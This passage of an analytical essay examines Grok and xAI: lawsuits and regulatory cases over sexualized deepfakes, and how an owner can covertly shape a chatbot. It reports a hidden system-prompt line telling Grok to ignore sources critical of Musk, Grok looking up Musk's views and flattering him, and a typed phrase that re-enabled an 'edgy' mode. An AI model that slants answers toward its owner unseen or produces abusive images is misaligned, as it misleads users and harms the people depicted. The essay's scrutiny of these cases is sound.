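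Vergnolle cites other plaintiffs who accuse xAI of failing to install "industry-standard guardrails" and, in a lawsuit reported in September, of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. According to Clubic, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million when it prepared to list its shares. Investors can treat that potential loss as a cost of doing business.

xAI has also gone to court itself. In July it filed suit in Texas against a 67-year-old man whom it accuses of using Grok to sexualize images of adults and children, as reported in 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026). Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) introduces him as someone who thought he could do anything with Grok "en toute impunité", with complete impunity. The suit may deter others,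 and the attorneys general had asked xAI to act against such users. It also lets the company appear in court as the injured party, and it leaves open what xAI owed the people in the pictures.

The Take It Down Act gave platforms until May 2026 to let people report such images and have them removed. Warzel said he didn't think the law could keep up with the technology. A removal process was certainly needed, since almost 30 percent of the images of children found by the Center for Countering Digital Hate were still on X a week or more after someone had flagged them. But removal on request helps only after an image exists and somebody has found it. Another gap, which the legal scholar Mary Anne Franks describes in The Politic's *Undressed by Algorithm*, is that the act lets a person who appears in an image distribute it, so a man who edits himself into a fabricated picture of a woman might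 be allowed to share it.

In Britain, Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Digital Policy Alert, it decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, which left only X under investigation. In October, after X changed its age checks, Ofcom set aside the questions about children's access to pornography but kept those about illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records no finding against X at that point. Before fining X, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond in full. X could still be penalized, but the slow process gives an owner who just keeps going, as Warzel describes Musk, plenty of time to do so.

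The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, the week a separate EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle asks, much as Warzel does, what regulators can hope to achieve on contested harms if they fail on the most clearly illegal ones.

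The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, before the image scandal, for breaching transparency duties, partly because X sold "verified" badges without properly checking who was buying them. It accepted X's proposed remedies the following July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The fine was not a consequence of Grok's images, but it does count against Warzel's idea that there can be no line at all if there is none on those images, because European regulators had enforced a more mundane rule first.

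French prosecutors have pursued Musk personally. They widened an existing investigation of X's algorithms to cover Grok's Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes, and police searched X's Paris office on 3 February (Indonesia Tribune, *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk, who had called the original investigation politically motivated, did not appear when summoned for questioning on 20 April.

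His absence didn't stop the case. By 7 May investigating judges had taken it over, and the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and the companies under formal investigation. If he stays away again, the judges can still place him under formal investigation by issuing a warrant, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in late August Johanna Brousse, head of the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for that step in a forthcoming book.

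## How much power owners have over AI systems

Warzel made his broadest claim in an Atlantic passage written with Matteo Wong, which the essayist Alan Jacobs reposted on his blog, ayjay, on 21 November 2025. They wrote that "the whims and desires of wealthy and powerful men" create unstable conditions for everyone else. They granted that no other major chatbot had gone wrong in the way Grok had, but said a company could subtly adjust any of them to promote a viewpoint or manipulate its users. They added that AI companies also introduce biases into their models by accident and then struggle to remove them.

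The argument holds only if a few people own the important systems, those owners can change them without anybody noticing, users have no good way to detect or contest the changes, and no outside body is checking. The remark about accidents complicates the argument, because an owner who can't remove a bias from his own chatbot has less power over it than one who can tune it at will.

### Changing a chatbot unseen

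Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Grok answered a question about Musk's character with a long list of criticisms, including that people had criticised many of his posts for promoting misinformation about elections and COVID-19. The following month, users discovered an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025).

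The two events are connected only by their subject, and xAI withdrew the instruction after people complained. But the instruction is the clearest example of what Warzel and Wong describe. One sentence made Grok discard a whole class of evidence, and a user who read the resulting answer would have had no reason to think anything was missing.

Changing a chatbot's manner is even easier. Grok once had a "Fun Mode", which xAI described as "edgy". xAI removed the button for it in December 2024, but users could still turn it on by typing "activate fun mode", according to *Just Asking Questions* (2025), a test of how chatbots handle conspiracy theories. The researchers treated Grok in Fun Mode as a separate chatbot from ordinary Grok, although the underlying model was the same.

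In July 2025 Willison asked the new Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Willison found no instruction to do this, which makes the behavior harder to blame on anyone. His best guess was that the model had picked up that Musk owns xAI and so looked up Musk's views when asked for its own.

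Semafor's *Musk will power X through regardless of CEO exit* likewise treats the searches as a probable mistake, and notes that Grok listed them in its reasoning steps, which some chatbots display before an answer. A company that wanted to secretly align its chatbot with its owner would be unlikely to leave the searches visible. But even if nobody ordered the searches, the result for the user is much the same, since Musk's opinion still goes into the answer.

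For about a week in November, Grok frequently ranked Musk ahead of other public figures regardless of category, in posts that later disappeared, according to The Express Tribune's *Grok AI makes bizarre claims* (2025). The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* lists Grok's claims that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, funnier than Jerry Seinfeld and better at resurrection than Jesus. Musk said "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into absurd praise. That may explain some answers, but many questions were open-ended, as The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* points out.

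TechCrunch's *Grok says Elon Musk is better than basically everyone except Shohei Ohtani* (2025) has the most useful evidence on the cause. Its reporter asked Grok to choose a pitcher from among Musk and three of the best in baseball. Grok chose Musk because he would engineer a pitching machine. But it rated Noah Lyles a faster sprinter than Musk, Simone Biles a better gymnast and Beyoncé a better singer. An instruction to always put Musk first would probably not produce those exceptions. The answers look more like the result of a strong bias in the model that an obvious enough fact can override.

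xAI seems to have thought so too. It had written into Grok's system prompt that mirroring Musk's remarks "is not the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that a fix to the underlying model was on the way. If xAI meant this, then four months after Willison's discovery it was still trying to get its owner's opinions out of its own product. This supports Warzel and Wong's point about accidental bias, and counts against any picture of Musk adjusting Grok's opinions with a dial.

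Grok has also continued to contradict Musk. It called The Atlantic and the BBC credible sources, which made him furious, according to Futurism, much as its answer about political violence did in June 2025. Musk can respond by ordering new instructions and training. An owner with that authority can repeatedly push a chatbot in a chosen direction, but apparently can't dictate what it will say in any given conversation.

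### What users can detect

All of these cases became public because the result was ridiculous or because Grok revealed its instructions or reasoning. After the Hitler posts, The Ringer (2025) asked what would have happened if someone had made Grok only "3 percent antisemitic". No single answer would have much effect, but millions of people would read slightly slanted answers for years. The journalist Heather Bryant made a similar point about the November flattery in a post that Kirschenbaum quotes in *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* (2026). She couldn't understand how people could watch Grok do this and not suspect that other companies' chatbots could be manipulated in the same way, only less obviously.

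The known cases are weak evidence of how common careful tuning is, since careful tuning wouldn't cause a scandal. This also makes the suspicion very hard to refute, because someone who already believes that every chatbot is slightly rigged can take a year without a scandal as confirmation.

Researchers can test whether a chatbot's political slant has changed, but they need many answers to do it. Suppose a chatbot takes one party's side on 50 percent of a set of evenly balanced questions, and on 53 percent after an update. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 4,300 answers from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing the shift from random variation. No ordinary user will see that many. A university could collect them fairly cheaply, but it would have to start before the update, because the company may withdraw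 the old version.

Grok's replies are public, which makes this kind of study easier. For *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues collected 500 exchanges a day from 15 August to 17 November 2025, spread over the hours of the day in proportion to use, 41,735 in total. After checking that a Google model mostly agreed with human coders, they used it to sort the exchanges by purpose. About 51 percent were requests for information, 21.7 percent were for fact-checking, 12.8 percent were for opinions or advice, and 12.4 percent were creative. *Asking Grok* (2026), which used different categories, found that 17.8 percent of requests were to verify a claim and that most users called on Grok only once.

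Mei and colleagues studied what people use Grok for and didn't measure whether its answers leaned towards Musk. They also stopped collecting data just before the flattery drew wide attention. Their data still give a sense of how much influence a slant could have. Half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after two days, but people called on Grok more than 7.1 million times in the last week of August. It answered about 62 percent of requests over the whole period, and at that rate it would have posted some 4.4 million replies that week. A small bias spread over that many small audiences is close to what The Ringer had in mind.

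X also has Community Notes, in which users write corrections to false posts and rate one another's. No single person writes the result, so it might serve as a check on the owner's chatbot. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about. X displayed a note on only 968 of them, or 3.3 percent, while Grok gave 30,390 answers. Grok typically took 59 seconds to answer, while notes, when they appeared, came a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. The comparison favours Grok because the sample included only posts on which someone had already asked for it. Still, a reader who wants to check one of those posts within the hour will usually have only Grok's answer.

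In a 2026 podcast episode, *Chris Hayes on Calibrating Your AI Anxiety*, Warzel and the television host Chris Hayes discussed the power to control what people learn about the candidates in an election. The transcript credits Warzel with calling this "a frontier that we haven't breached yet". This claim is more modest than the one about whims and desires, and it fits the evidence better. The evidence shows that owners have the means, but not that anyone has used them to swing an election.

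### Musk's companies and the government

Musk fits the argument best on ownership. SpaceX's purchase of xAI put X, Grok and Grok's data centres inside one company. When SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, Musk kept control of the shareholder votes, so the new investors can't overrule him. Mark Zuckerberg has similar control at Meta. A handful of companies own the leading chatbots, but only some of those companies have one man in control. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, though he was back within days after staff and investors revolted.

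Warzel was worried about Musk's reach into government before he wrote about Grok. In February 2025, he and Ian Bogost published "The Government's Computing Experts Say They Are Terrified" in The Atlantic, about the access Musk's cost-cutting team was gaining to federal computer systems. Musk later left the government, but its use of Grok expanded.

Cortellessa's *What Trump Has Built* (2026), a profile in TIME, reports that Musk returned to the Oval Office in December 2025 for a secret meeting at which Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduces the passage. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was there said Grok replied that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro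 the next month, and people celebrated in the streets. Trump reportedly concluded that Grok was ingenious.

The headline of Zhang's *Trump Used Grok to Help Talk Him Into Illegal Invasion of Venezuela* (2026) goes further than this account. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats, and none of the officials in the passage says that Grok's answer changed his plans. There is also no sign that Musk had shaped the answer, and other chatbots might well have given the same one. The setting should still worry people, because if a president consults one company's chatbot about a military operation while the company's owner is visiting, a slight slant in the answer could matter a great deal, and no one outside the room would see the exchange.

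The Pentagon's dependence on Grok is better documented, because an official described it under oath. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated that a government version of Grok had "enabled" American forces to use over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the war with Iran. Fields reported his statement in *Musk’s Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran* (2026) for The Hill. Stanley also listed routine uses, such as writing reports, planning logistics and managing personnel.

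Stanley made the statement to help xAI in court. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, accuses the company of illegally polluting the air around its data centre near Memphis, and the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case because the military needs the site. Stanley therefore had a strong incentive to make Grok sound indispensable, which is a reason to read his figures cautiously. "Enabled" could mean anything from choosing targets to summarising reports about them. But the court filing is strong evidence for Warzel's broader worry that once a government relies on an owner's system, it has a motive to protect him from other people's complaints, including those that have nothing to do with AI.

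### Outside auditors

The same administration has since asked AI companies to accept some oversight. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are parties to an accord the White House reached with the industry in September 2026. On 3 December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the same timetable.

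People outside these companies will soon look at their models. But the accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company hires its own auditor, and none of the deadlines that Reuters lists requires it to publish the auditor's findings. At SpaceX, the board committee would consist of directors elected by a shareholder vote that Musk controls.

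A bigger problem is that the auditors may not be checking for what worries Warzel, an AI system that does what its owner wants. The companies said their controls would monitor the "alignment" of models to make sure they don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways, which deals with systems that act against their company's wishes. An auditor could pass a chatbot for always following its instructions, even if those instructions favour the owner's politics.

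The people supervising the accord don't seem likely to close that gap. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head the task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), and one of its reported aims is to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). It also isn't obvious that Warzel should want them to close the gap, because a White House that could audit chatbots for political bias could also pressure companies whose chatbots criticised the president. European regulators are more independent of Musk, but their Grok cases mainly concern illegal content.

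Transparency is another possible check. In *We're All Trying to Find the Guy Who Did This*, DiResta argues that AI systems are never neutral, because people build them through many choices, and that the remedy is to be transparent about those choices. This avoids having a government decide what counts as balanced. It would have exposed the February 2025 instruction at once. It would do less about a leaning in the model's weights, which nobody can read directly, and it depends on companies publishing everything, which xAI failed to do in July 2025.

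### Competition and The Atlantic's owner

People who dislike Grok can use something else. Jacobs ended his post by suggesting that readers might give up mainstream AI and social media. Many people have at least chosen a different chatbot. Kirschenbaum calls Grok "a B-list contestant", with far fewer users than ChatGPT. xAI doesn't seem to be winning on quality either. When Musk made a deal with his rival Anthropic in 2026, Platformer's *Did xAI just concede the AI race?* argued that he wouldn't have made it if he were ahead. Users' ability to leave limits Musk's power, because an owner whose chatbot embarrasses people loses them to competitors. Warzel and Wong's passage doesn't mention this limit.

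However, competition pushes companies to fix only the faults that customers can see, so it does little about the quiet tuning that Warzel and Wong describe. It also doesn't protect people who never chose the product. Readers see Grok's replies in threads without asking for them, and in October 2025 Musk said that Grok would read every post on X and watch every video to decide what to show each user. Kirschenbaum gives the example of a doctor's diagnostic software that somebody has tuned to an insurance company's preferences. The patient can't switch to a competitor and probably doesn't know that the doctor uses the software.

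Warzel's writing in 2026 moves toward a complaint about consent. His May essay "Too Much Is Happening Too Fast" is mostly about the frantic pace of talk about AI, which he thinks is almost unintelligible to anyone who doesn't follow it daily. On his podcast he has described a general malaise because too much is changing without most people having any say. This complaint would stand even if every chatbot were completely fair. It is also less specific to AI, since people had little say over the arrival of the smartphone either.

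Musk has a retort, which is that The Atlantic belongs to a billionaire too. Laurene Powell Jobs, the widow of Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs, has controlled it through her company, Emerson Collective, since 2017. The magazine has also had a corporate partnership with OpenAI, one of xAI's main competitors, since 2024. These ties don't make Warzel wrong about Grok, and his claim with Wong covers every major chatbot, including OpenAI's. But they weaken any suggestion that rich owners are a new danger to public knowledge, because a magazine's owner can also discourage a story before anyone commissions it, without readers knowing.

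Outsiders can check The Atlantic's output more easily than a chatbot's. The magazine's articles carry their writers' names, and every subscriber can read the same text, so a critic can quote a slanted paragraph and others can look it up. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, usually in private, and if its owner changes its instructions, earlier answers may be impossible to reproduce.
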